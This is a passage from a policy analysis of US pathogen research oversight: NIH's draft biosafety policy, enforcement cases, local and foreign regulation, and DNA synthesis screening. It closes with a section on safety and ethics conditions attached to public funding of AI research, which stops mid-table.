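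The draft would change what institutions must tell NIH and the public. In the table, BSL stands for biosafety level, the four-step scale of laboratory containment.

| | Current NIH Guidelines | Draft NIH biosafety policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the institution files | Registration of its IBC, with yearly updates | Written assurance, valid for up to four years once NIH approves it |
| Most serious accidents | Immediate report of clear exposures at BSL-2, and of clear or potential exposures at BSL-3 and BSL-4 | Notice within 24 hours, full report within 30 days |
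| Equipment failure at BSL-3 that backup systems contain | Report within 30 days if significant | Notice within 24 hours if a release was possible |
| Research animal bites a worker at BSL-2; first aid only | Report to NIH if significant | Report to the IBC, not to NIH |
| Public access to accident reports | On request, under freedom of information law | On the institution's website, after redactions |
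| Minutes of IBC meetings | On the institution's website | On the institution's website, in a set format |

According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, a web page for grantees, institutions must post the minutes of committee meetings held on or after 1 June 2025. Before that, members of the public had to ask the institution for them. They still usually learn of an approval only after it has been given. Under the draft, a committee would have until its next meeting to approve the minutes, and the scientist could start work in the meantime.

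An accident at the University of Wisconsin–Madison shows why the wording of these duties matters. In December 2019, an air hose came loose from a trainee's protective hood during an H5N1 experiment with ferrets. The Guidelines require an immediate report of a potential exposure in a high-containment laboratory, but the university, which had judged that the trainee was not exposed, told NIH about two months later. The draft would leave less room for that judgment because it would require institutions to report equipment failures in such laboratories.

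Stricter reporting could also discourage people from admitting small errors, especially if their employer has to publish the reports. NIH's answer is a separate national data centre where institutions could report near-misses confidentially. NIH could not use those reports to punish anyone unless the incident had led to an infection or a release. Pilots have a similar arrangement, reporting errors to NASA instead of the regulator that licenses them. A laboratory would still have to decide whether an event such as a loose hose was a near-miss, which it could report confidentially, or an incident that it had to publish.

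The four-year assurance may prove to be NIH's strongest enforcement tool. By withdrawing its approval, NIH could stop all of an institution's research covered by the policy. Federal officials already have a comparable power over research on human volunteers. In July 2001 they suspended Johns Hopkins University's assurance after the death of Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer in an asthma study. Nearly all of the university's federally supported research on people stopped, and within days it had agreed to a plan for re-reviewing its studies. Because a suspension stops so much research, few institutions would risk one over a missing committee approval, but officials may also hesitate to impose one when only one laboratory is at fault.

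### What investigators have found

In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania after doctors gave him a modified adenovirus. The NIH Guidelines required researchers to report serious adverse events in such trials to NIH. After his death, NIH asked everyone running trials with adenoviruses to report all such events, and it received 691 reports. Researchers had previously reported only 39 of them, or about 6 percent.

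Many of the patients in these trials were gravely ill, and most of the events probably had nothing to do with the treatment. Some researchers had reported to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and thought that was enough. The 691 reports therefore measure how many researchers ignored or misunderstood a funding condition, not how much harm they did. They are the clearest evidence that a reporting rule can fail for years without the funder noticing, because an agency that receives few reports may conclude that little is going wrong.

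In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, tested the biosafety committees by asking several hundred of them for their minutes, which the NIH Guidelines required institutions to provide on request. Many committees sent nothing useful, some blacked out most of the text, and others turned out to have met rarely or not at all. The group published the results as *Mandate for Failure*. The group had an obvious point of view, and a committee that ignored its letter may still have reviewed experiments carefully. But institutions had to provide minutes to anyone who asked, so each refusal was itself a breach.

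The review of pandemic pathogens had a different weakness: agencies referred very few projects to it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the 2017 P3CO framework in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). The framework required agencies such as NIH to send certain proposals to their parent department for review. In more than five years the department reviewed three, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. The department's recommendations were not binding on the agency that would fund the work.

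A total of three doesn't prove that agencies overlooked anything, since few scientists propose to enhance a potential pandemic pathogen. GAO criticized the department for having no way to tell whether they had. Agencies had to refer research that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use such a pathogen, but nobody had defined the phrase. GAO concluded that this left the department "without assurance the department is reviewing all necessary research proposals", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. GAO recommended a written standard for the phrase. It also asked the department to tell researchers, Congress and the public who took part in reviews and what expertise they had, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*.

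The 2026 policy addresses part of this problem. The new review body must publish an annual account of its recommendations and provide its members' names. It should also receive the attestations instead of waiting for an agency to refer a project. But agencies and scientists must now interpret "non-trivial likelihood" and "substantial risk", which are no more exact than "reasonably anticipated".

In the same month as GAO's report, the health department's inspector general published an audit of NIH's grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organization that had passed some of its money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Fera (2023) noted in *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research* that the two reports found related deficiencies. The auditors examined three awards worth about $8 million and identified roughly $89,000 of improper spending, but their more serious findings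 concerned supervision. A progress report due in 2019 reached NIH almost two years late, and NIH was slow to pursue it. EcoHealth replied that NIH's online system had locked it out.

One of the EcoHealth grants contained a condition much like the new 24-hour rule, but it set a numerical threshold, which the 2026 policy does not. If an altered bat coronavirus grew more than ten times as well as the original, the scientists had to stop and tell NIH immediately. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than those infected with the original. NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report this right away, and EcoHealth said that it had described the result in an earlier progress report. NIH and EcoHealth disagreed about whether EcoHealth had complied, even though the condition included a number.

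### Sanctions since 1980

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, became the first prominent scientist to lose funding for breaking NIH's rules on recombinant DNA. In 1980 he inserted recombinant genes into bone marrow cells from two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without approval from his university's committee. The table compares his case with the best-known later ones.

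| Who | What went wrong | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Cline, 1980–81 | Unapproved gene therapy on two patients abroad | Gave up his post as division chief; lost some federal grants; NIH put his later work under special scrutiny |
| University of Pennsylvania, 2000–05 | Alleged false statements and reporting failures in the Gelsinger trial | The FDA halted its gene therapy trials; the university paid about $517,000 without admitting liability; the FDA restricted the lead scientist's clinical work |
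| Texas A&M University, 2007–08 | Unreported infection and exposures of laboratory workers | Government halted its select agent research; university paid $1 million |
| Wuhan Institute of Virology, 2023 | Failure to supply laboratory records that NIH requested | Ten-year ban from federal funding |
| EcoHealth Alliance, 2020–25 | Late reporting and poor supervision of its work in Wuhan | NIH ended, then reinstated and suspended, a grant; five-year ban from federal funding |

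The government acted against Texas A&M under the Select Agent Regulations, and against the University of Pennsylvania under the FDA's powers and the False Claims Act. Only the cases of Cline, EcoHealth and the Wuhan institute were based mainly on the terms of federal grants. NIH is not known to have used Section I-D to cut off all of an institution's recombinant DNA funding. But lesser measures rarely become public, and NIH may have settled many breaches by asking an institution to correct them.

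Routine monitoring uncovered few of these problems. A death drew attention to the Pennsylvania trial, and newspapers made Cline's experiments public. The Sunshine Project exposed the Texas A&M infection through a records request, about a year after a worker caught *Brucella*, a bacterium on the select agent list, while cleaning equipment. NIH took more interest in EcoHealth after Covid-19 made EcoHealth's work in Wuhan a political issue. A breach that an audit caught early would be less likely to become famous, but as of 2026 these famous cases give scientists little reason to worry about auditors.

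The sanctions were also slow. More than five years passed between Gelsinger's death and the settlement, and between EcoHealth's missed deadline and its ban. NIH acted quickly once, when it terminated a grant to EcoHealth in April 2020, but the inspector general later found the termination improper because NIH had given no valid reason under the grant rules and had not told EcoHealth how to appeal. In Texas, by contrast, federal officials stopped the select agent work within three months of learning about the infection.

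The 2026 policy allows bans of up to five years, longer than most recipients would have faced before. Federal rules generally limit funding bans to three years, though officials can impose longer ones in serious cases, as they did with EcoHealth and the Wuhan institute. The policy's penalties are subject to existing law, so an accused university could still demand notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. The policy also lets agencies withhold a payment or add conditions to an award, which they may find easier than imposing a ban.

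### The case for and against self-review

Committee members who work for the university have an employer that stands to gain from the grant, since it receives overhead payments on top of the research costs. A member who rejects a colleague's proposal may also soon have an experiment reviewed by that colleague. The draft NIH policy bars members from reviewing projects in which they take part or have a financial interest, but it can't remove their shared interest in the university's success.

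The draft also lets a member who withdraws from a decision count towards the quorum. If three members of a five-person committee attended and one withdrew, two people could approve an experiment with a dangerous pathogen. Neither would have to come from outside the university, because the draft requires the university to appoint two outside members but doesn't require them to attend.

Committees make mistakes even when nobody has an obvious conflict of interest. In the mid-2000s, the committee at the University of Wisconsin–Madison approved BSL-3 work with complete DNA copies of the Ebola virus genome. The scientist followed the committee's decision, which misjudged what the NIH Guidelines required. The work stopped after NIH told the university that it had to be done in a BSL-4 lab, which the university didn't have.

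The case for local review is mainly practical. Members of a university's committee know whether the air handling in a particular building keeps breaking down, and whether a laboratory has just lost its most experienced technician. A federal reviewer with a written plan would know neither. NIH relies on this knowledge in its draft, which lets a committee demand stricter containment than NIH has approved. No national body could follow every university project in the country. A scientist can also ask a local committee for advice while her experiment is still easy to change.

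Moving decisions to federal officials wouldn't remove the conflict of interest either. NIH wants the research it funds to succeed, and under the 2017 framework it decided which proposals to refer for outside review. It decided against referring EcoHealth's coronavirus work. The 2025 suspensions also began with self-review, since NIH required all its grantees to examine their ongoing research, as the University of Maine told its scientists. The single review body is an improvement because it separates judging how dangerous research is from deciding which research to support, at least for the proposals that reach it.

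Openness can make up for some of the weaknesses of self-review. The Texas A&M case shows what one determined outsider can do with access to records, and published minutes and accident reports would make such work easier. The 2026 policy requires much less openness than NIH's biosafety rules. The new institutional committees need not publish minutes, members may have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and universities must keep sensitive information from the public. This secrecy makes misuse harder, but outsiders will also find it harder to check a committee's decisions about the most dangerous experiments than its decisions about routine laboratory safety.

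Universities could reduce the problem by exchanging reviewers. The 2026 policy requires committee members to have expertise and no conflict of interest, but it doesn't require them to work for the institution. A virologist from another state could judge the influenza project without gaining from the grant, and could read the confidential parts of the plan under the same non-disclosure agreement as the other members. She would know less about the building, so the committee would still need local members. NIH also allows institutions to use biosafety committees run by outside firms, but a firm that depends on universities for its fees has a financial incentive not to refuse their projects too often.

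## Reaching laboratories that take no federal money

A company that pays for its own pathogen research has no federal award to lose, so officials need another way to get it to follow safety rules. NIH has asked companies to follow its rules voluntarily, some cities have made those rules local law, and federal agencies have begun to influence the firms that sell DNA to laboratories. Congress could regulate every laboratory directly, as Canada and Britain have done, but apart from the select agent laws, it has mostly left private pathogen research unregulated.

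### Companies that volunteer

Section IV-D of the NIH Guidelines encourages companies and individuals working alone to adopt the same standards as a funded university, even if they don't have to. NIH added the first version in 1980, when companies were starting to use recombinant DNA to make drugs, and adapted its usual procedures to suit those companies.

A company that volunteers sets up a biosafety committee, which reviews experiments much as a university's does. A university committee member can't vote on a project in which she has a direct financial interest, but NIH lets a volunteering company's employee with such an interest take part if she hasn't worked on the project and doesn't expect to. Almost everyone in a small biotechnology company may own shares, so without this exception there might be nobody left to vote. But it also means most of the people who approve an experiment may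 stand to profit from it. The exception doesn't apply to the committee's outside members.

Companies also worry about their secrets, because the public can request most records that NIH holds. A competitor could use a biosafety application to learn which genes a company was working on. A volunteering company can therefore mark information as confidential, and NIH must consult it before releasing any of that information. The company can also lend NIH its records and ask whether officials would have to disclose them. If it dislikes the answer, it can take the records back, and NIH must not keep a copy.

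Several young companies accepted oversight of this kind around 1980. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of recombinant DNA rules around Boston, describes firms that asked MIT's biohazards committee to review their plans before they sought public approval. When the Genetics Institute, a start-up founded by a Harvard biologist, wanted to rent space from a Boston hospital, the hospital promised to make the NIH Guidelines a term of the lease. In April 1981, The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that officials at Biogen, another start-up, said they would be happy to follow the Guidelines. These companies had good reason to accept oversight, because they needed permits and tolerant neighbours, and Congress had recently considered binding rules.

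A company has other reasons to follow the NIH Guidelines today. If a worker falls ill or an escaped microbe harms someone, the injured person's lawyer can point to them as evidence of what a careful laboratory would have done. Insurers may ask about biosafety for the same reason. The Food and Drug Administration inspects the factories of companies that sell biological drugs, though mainly for product quality. A company that wants to test a gene therapy at a hospital that receives NIH money for recombinant research needs approval from the hospital's biosafety committee, because the hospital's funding condition covers the trial.

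Liability is a weak substitute for inspection, because a lawsuit comes after the harm and the injured person has to prove what caused it. Becky McClain, a former Pfizer scientist in Connecticut, believed that an engineered virus in her laboratory had made her ill, which the company denied. In 2010 a jury awarded her $1.37 million for retaliation after she raised safety concerns, but the judge had dismissed her claim over the exposure. The federal workplace safety agency can act against any private employer that exposes staff to recognized serious hazards, but it has no general standard for laboratories that handle pathogens.

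Nobody seems to have published a recent survey of how many American companies without federal funding follow the Guidelines, or how closely. A company that follows them voluntarily can stop at any time, and is most likely to do so when a committee blocks a valuable experiment. NIH could then only ask it to reconsider.

### Cambridge turns the Guidelines into law

In 1976 Harvard planned to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings on whether such research belonged in a crowded city. The council stopped the experiments for three months, then for four more, and appointed a review board of mostly residents who were not scientists. The council relied on Massachusetts cities' broad powers to prevent dangers to public health, so it didn't matter who paid for the research.

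The board recommended letting the work continue under rules stricter than NIH's. On 7 February 1977 the council voted nine to none for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance required "all recombinant DNA experiments" in the city to follow the NIH Guidelines, so a company with no federal money had the same basic duties as Harvard.

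The city added requirements of its own. Laboratories had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect any that had survived in their workers' intestines. A city committee could visit laboratories, and its members reviewed every proposal. If NIH later relaxed the containment for a type of experiment, the committee still had to approve the lower level. The council banned experiments that needed more than P3 containment, the second-highest level. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that he wanted to do research that was "legal by NIH" but illegal in Cambridge. Breaking the rules could cost $200 a day, and the city's health commissioner could close the laboratory.

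At first the ordinance mostly governed Harvard and MIT, which already had to follow NIH's rules. By 1980 the city's committee had too few members to function. A later ordinance had also repealed the 1977 rules by accident. The mistake came to light when Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory, and the company then helped the city revive the rules.

Biogen's managers knew that Cambridge had stricter rules than most American cities, but its scientific advisers wanted a laboratory close to Harvard and MIT. The neighbouring towns had few suitable sites, and nobody knew what rules they might adopt. In Cambridge, as one executive put it, the battle had already "been fought". Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It objected only to an annual public review of its permit, because it did not want to spend millions of dollars on a plant that the city might close a year later.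 In April 1981 the council extended the ordinance to cover large-scale production and made companies share the cost of enforcement. The council also replaced the annual review with an annual inspection. Only Vellucci voted against the changes.

A lack of local rules could make it harder for a company to open a laboratory. The Genetics Institute planned one in Somerville, a neighbor of Cambridge, but Somerville had never regulated recombinant DNA. About 200 residents came to a meeting in early 1981, and the city refused a permit and considered a ban. The company moved its plans to Boston, where residents also demanded new rules, and in 1982 it settled in Cambridge.

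In June that year, while Biogen was seeking permission to expand, one of its technicians poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the bacteria were harmless, but its president ended up taking samples from the sewers and answering questions from city officials, neither of which NIH could have required.

### What happened to the industry

The Boston area later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, and other towns copied Cambridge. Scheffler counts ninety communities with their own rules by 2024. From the mid-1980s, property developers and the industry's trade association were the main advocates of such rules. Banks were reluctant to lend for a specialized laboratory that neighbours might prevent from opening, so some lenders and landlords asked the Cambridge committee for proof that the city had approved a company. Fitchburg, in central Massachusetts,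 applies its rules to both public and private institutions and lists promoting the growth of biotechnology as one of their purposes.

In MIT's article *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), Scheffler says that regulation gave companies the certainty they needed to build. The record supports the narrower claim that Biogen and the Genetics Institute preferred Cambridge's rules to the unpredictable reactions of nearby towns. Neither company had the option of a place that reliably promised no rules, and both badly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. A city with the same rules but no such universities might have lost them. In a 1990 survey, two-thirds of companies worried that local regulation would be an obstacle.

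California companies more often avoided local rules. Genentech chose South San Francisco partly because its managers feared public demands for regulation elsewhere. Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed rules too, Cetus stayed and hoped nobody would enforce them.

Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and one of Biogen's founders, feared that Cambridge's rules would delay his research, so he took important gene cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British government laboratory. This is better evidence of displacement than the cases usually cited in debates about funding rules, because Gilbert moved the work to avoid a particular regulation. But Porton Down was a high-security facility, so the work did not move to a less careful setting.

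A city's rules also apply only within its borders, and its fines may be trivial to a large company. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), a later version of the ordinance, sets a fine of $300 per violation per day. A company that broke one rule every day for a year would owe $109,500, far less than a high-containment laboratory costs to run. The city has more power over laboratories through its ability to suspend or revoke their annual permits, and to close a laboratory at once if there is an immediate and severe threat to public health.

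Borrowing NIH's rules also makes a city dependent on NIH. Under the 1993 ordinance, NIH's revisions to the Guidelines, or substitutions for them, apply in Cambridge once the health commissioner approves them or sixty days pass without a decision. If NIH abolishes the Guidelines, the last version stays in force in the city. The draft NIH biosafety policy would replace the Guidelines with rules of a different scope, so Cambridge would have to decide whether that was a substitution or an abolition. Either way, the ordinance would still cover only the use of recombinant DNA.

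States can cover more territory. Maryland and New York passed laws on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s. California considered a tougher bill but did not enact it. The governor supported the bill, according to *One city's concern* (1977), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. In 2023 Florida banned research reasonably likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen anywhere in the state, whoever funds it, but a company could still do the same experiment in Georgia.

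### Conditions on the buyers of DNA

Few laboratories make all their own DNA. A scientist usually sends a sequence to a supplier, which synthesizes the molecule and ships it within days. To screen an order before it ships, the supplier compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces US screening policy from voluntary guidance in 2010, through industry standards and a revision of the guidance in 2023, to a requirement attached to research funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set that requirement in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), issued under President Biden's executive order on AI. Institutions with federal life sciences funding were to buy synthetic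 DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. The same restriction applied to benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA.

Such a condition can affect suppliers that receive no federal grants themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier earns $800,000 a year in profit from federally funded customers and that screening would cost it $300,000. It will screen to keep those customers. Once it has paid for software and trained reviewers, it can check other orders for little extra money, so it may also screen orders from private companies that have never applied for a grant. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, a supplier's notice to its customers, lists the duties involved, which also include securing, storing and reporting data.

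For a supplier that earns only $100,000 from federally funded customers, however, screening would cost more than those customers are worth. The supplier would do better to serve private buyers who don't want their orders examined. This is a serious weakness, because someone planning to misuse DNA needs only one supplier that doesn't check.

Screening can also fail at suppliers that do it. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The fragments could not cause disease on their own, and the suppliers were not yet under the 2024 framework. But a funding condition that requires a university to buy from suppliers that say they screen doesn't ensure that the screening works.

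In May 2025, just after the framework took effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They missed that deadline by more than a year. In early September 2026, the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) was still promising a new framework on its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

Under the old framework, suppliers were to start looking on 13 October 2026 for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble a listed pathogen. This change makes sense as AI tools get better at designing sequences with no close natural relative. But it makes screening harder, because ordinary software can compare two sequences, while predicting what an unfamiliar one will do is partly a research problem. Eleven days before the change was due, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No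 Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had still not appeared.

By mid-November the government had issued the new policy, which still works through funding. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organization, calls the system workable for federally funded science and urges Congress to cover everyone else.

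Two bills in Congress aim to reach laboratories that take no federal money. One, from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require the Commerce Department and the White House science office to act on gene synthesis screening, and Representatives August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan have proposed a narrower one in the House, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. As of early December 2026, neither is known to have become law. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), suggests that Congress could build on the statutes behind the Select Agent Program, which already bind private companies.

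Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter of 3 June signed by life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials. ChinaTalk reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also backed it. Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to support a mandate, since it would impose the same costs on their cheaper competitors. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, an opinion article, makes this argument and proposes that Congress write into law what responsible companies already do.

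An American law would have limited force abroad, and China has about 34 percent of the world's suppliers by ChinaTalk's count. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty. That is plausible for suppliers with many American customers, but not for those that sell mainly at home. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules. Large suppliers might, for example, favour a standard that their software already meets and that a new competitor would struggle to afford.

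Even perfect screening of DNA orders would miss a private laboratory that made a virus more transmissible by growing it through many generations, without ordering any DNA. Screening also would not show whether the laboratory's air filters worked.

### Why Congress has not passed a general law

Congress came closest to regulating private recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978. One House bill would have extended NIH's standards to every laboratory for a limited period. Lawmakers disagreed over whether a federal law should override stricter local rules. In June 1978, The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that Harvard was determined to get federal control, largely because of its quarrels with the city of Cambridge. Some scientists lobbied against any statute, and new experiments suggested that the usual laboratory bacteria were less dangerous than feared. Lawmakers felt less pressure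 to act as the alarm faded, and neither chamber passed a bill.

Section 5 of Executive Order 14292 gave officials 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop and carry out a strategy for governing, limiting and tracking DGOF research that has no federal funding. They were to draft legislation for any powers they lacked. The White House is not known to have published the strategy or any draft legislation. More than eight months after the deadline, the U.S. Government wrote in its 2026 policy that "additional statutory action is required".

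The Risky Research Review Act, the best-known bill on risky pathogen research, would create an independent board with the power to block federal funding for high-risk life sciences research. Senator Rand Paul introduced it in 2024 and again in 2025. Agencies would have to follow the board's decisions, whereas the review body under the 2026 policy makes recommendations. But the bill concerns federal funding, so it would add no restrictions on a company that did not want that funding. As of early December 2026, the bill is not known to have passed.

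### Canada and Britain

Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires a licence for most work with human pathogens in Risk Group 2 or above, and with certain toxins. Companies need the same licence as universities. The Act covers both natural and engineered microbes. People who handle the most security-sensitive agents also need a security clearance. Federal inspectors can enter laboratories, and serious offences can lead to prison.

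Britain regulates engineered organisms through its law on health and safety at work. In 1978, the year the last American bills failed, it first required laboratories to notify the authorities of genetic manipulation. Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, a laboratory must assess the risks, take advice from a safety committee and notify the Health and Safety Executive before it first uses its premises for such work. Activities fall into four classes of risk. A laboratory must notify the regulator of Class 2 work and get its consent before starting Class 3 or 4 work. Northern Ireland has a counterpart to the 2014 regulations, and separate regulations cover natural pathogens.

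The table covers the case of a private company that wants to engineer a seasonal influenza virus to spread more easily. The company has no federal funding, and the strain is not a select agent.

| Location | What the company needs before it starts | Who can inspect | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the United States | No federal biosafety permit | Workplace safety officials | Fines for exposing workers to serious hazards |
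| Cambridge, Massachusetts | Annual city permit and biosafety committee approval | City biosafety committee | Daily fines, loss of permit, closure |
| Canada | Federal licence | Federal inspectors | Loss of licence, fines, prison |
| Great Britain | Notification, and consent if the work is Class 3 or 4 | Health and Safety Executive | Orders to stop work, fines, prison |

A biosafety regulator can license a laboratory and approve its containment without deciding whether anyone should do a particular experiment or publish the method. The Alberta team assembled horsepox virus while Canada's Act was fully in force. A statute that copied the Canadian or British approach would extend something like the draft NIH biosafety policy to private laboratories, but the United States would still need separate rules on dual-use research.

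### Statute or funding condition

The simplest argument for a statute is that a virus is equally dangerous whoever funds the research. A law would also stop laboratories from escaping the safety rules by replacing a federal grant with private money. Critics can reply that a general law would burden thousands of laboratories that pose little danger, including small companies that have never needed a biosafety committee. Britain's graded classes are a reasonable answer because they place most of the burden on riskier work.

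A statute can also give inspectors the right to enter laboratories and set penalties that affect a company with no grant to lose. In the Texas A&M case, officials acting under the Select Agent Regulations stopped the work within months of learning about an infection, while NIH's disputes with EcoHealth lasted years. A business like the one in Reedley might still escape notice, but once officials found it, they could act against it for operating without a licence.

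Inspection powers do not guarantee safety. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright, in southern England, shared by a public research institute and a private vaccine company, both licensed by the government. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains, whose repair had been delayed by a dispute over who should pay. The ministry that licensed the site was also a major funder of the institute, and a later review recommended that the Health and Safety Executive regulate such laboratories instead. NIH has a similar conflict of interest, which a separate regulator could avoid.

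The usual argument for funding conditions is that agencies can write them quickly. NIH issued its Guidelines sixteen months after the Asilomar meeting, while Canada's Act became law in 2009 but didn't fully take effect until December 2015. However, two recent American policies, the 2026 federal policy and the replacement screening policy, were long overdue.

Funding conditions are also easier to revise, which matters when the science changes. Officials can relax a rule that turns out to be pointless, as NIH did repeatedly after 1976, but they can also abandon a useful one. The 2024 screening requirement was in doubt within about a year of publication, after some suppliers had already prepared for it. Biogen's experience suggests that companies may accept a strict rule more readily than a changeable one, because they have to build laboratories to last for decades.

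A legislature can regulate laboratories without writing every technical detail into law. Cambridge did so in 1977 by requiring laboratories to follow the NIH Guidelines "or any amendment thereof". Congress could require every laboratory to register, report accidents and admit inspectors, and let an agency set and update containment levels. The agency would still have to follow rulemaking procedures, which can take years, but Congress would not have to pass a new Act whenever a novel agent appeared.

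Supporters of funding conditions also point out that NIH employs people who understand the experiments and that universities already know its procedures. A new regulator would have to recruit such people and might write clumsy rules while it learned. But this argument concerns which agency should do the work, and Congress could give NIH's scientists an advisory role while another agency handles enforcement.

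A criminal ban would be hard to word. A scientist only loses a grant when an agency refuses to fund an experiment because of a disputed forecast of its result, but if Congress made the same experiment a crime, she could go to prison over that forecast. A court might also find the law too vague to enforce. A licensing law depends less on forecasts, because an inspector can check whether a company has registered its laboratory or reported an infection. Congress could therefore require licences for private pathogen research now and limit criminal bans to a few experiments that it can describe precisely.

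Such a law would still need supporters. Companies that screen DNA orders have an interest in making their competitors do the same, but private pathogen laboratories have shown little sign of seeking federal licences. Massachusetts biotechnology companies began to promote local rules only after their lenders and landlords wanted proof of approval. If insurers or investors demanded similar proof from laboratories elsewhere, some might prefer a single federal licence to answering different questions from every bank and town.

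## Public money and public resources in AI development

A company can train an AI model without a public grant, just as it can study a virus without one. But AI developers also use resources that governments pay for or control, including scientific data, supercomputers, land and large contracts. Governments and universities have attached safety or ethics terms to some of these, and researchers have proposed terms for others. Most of the terms in use bind academics. Federal officials dropped the main set aimed at frontier AI developers after about six months. The best-known contract dispute began because the government wanted a developer to impose fewer limits.

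### Research grants

Public funders often ask applicants how their research will affect society. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), for example, judges proposals on their "broader impacts" as well as their intellectual merit. But applicants have little incentive to mention possible harms, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), because funders' criteria mostly refer to public benefit. A scientist who explains how someone could misuse her model may weaken her application.

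Stanford University has tried asking about harms separately. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) designed the Ethics and Society Review, described in *ESR*, for a large AI institute on campus. The institute does not release a grant until the researchers have completed the review. Universities already have review boards that protect people who take part in experiments, but under federal guidance, those boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, so most AI research falls outside their review.

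Applicants write a statement, often about a page long, on the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and explain how their research design will reduce those risks. The organizers added the requirement to explain the design after early applicants named risks and then argued that they were unlikely. The institute judges scientific merit first and sends the proposals it wants to fund to a panel of faculty from fields such as computer science, philosophy, medicine and sociology. At least two panellists read each proposal and score their concern from one to five. The panel then recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond to its comments, but the institute makes the final decision.

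One team proposed a way to sense stress at work and acknowledged that oppressive governments or employers might use it for surveillance. Its statement promised to take privacy seriously but didn't explain how. After the panel asked for specifics, the team agreed to describe its privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. These descriptions might influence other scientists, but they wouldn't stop an employer from using the finished technology without the protections.

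In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the smaller ones, and eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 smaller projects, panellists raised an issue the researchers had not mentioned. Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the smaller projects, and 23 of the 35 replied. Of those who answered, 58 percent felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

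The evidence that researchers changed their projects is weaker. Only four of the 16 interviewed could name a specific change they had made, though one of them was rethinking the main research question. Others had barely started and expected the review to affect their projects later. Bernstein and colleagues also warn that they did not measure anyone's attitudes beforehand, and that some applicants had chosen this grant programme because it included the review.

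One survey result supports making the review a condition of funding. Among researchers whom the panel did not ask to revise anything, 37 percent would take part again only if they had to, so a voluntary service would have missed them. But the condition covers only projects that seek this institute's money, so a Stanford professor with a corporate grant can do similar work without a review. Once the money is paid, the panel can do little except look at the project again when the researchers file their annual grant report.

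The European Union sets similar conditions on a much larger scale through Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, which has a budget of about €95 billion. Applicants complete an ethics self-assessment that includes questions about AI, and ethics experts screen the proposals in line for funding. Evaluators also consider whether a proposed AI system is technically robust. If the ethics experts find a serious problem, the European Commission can add requirements to the grant agreement, such as appointing an independent ethics adviser. It can also check compliance during the project and reduce or end the grant if the recipient breaks the terms.

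The Commission therefore has a contractual remedy that Stanford's panel lacks. Companies can also join Horizon Europe projects, and must then follow the ethics terms in their part of the work. But these terms apply only to the project, so they would not cover a general-purpose model that the company developed with its own money.

### Pathogen data and biological models

Some AI models are trained on biological data to predict or design proteins and genomes. Publicly funded laboratories produce much of this data, so funders could influence the models by setting terms for it, even though the 2026 federal biology policy exempts most purely computational research.

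*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting newly created data into five Biosecurity Data Levels based on what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
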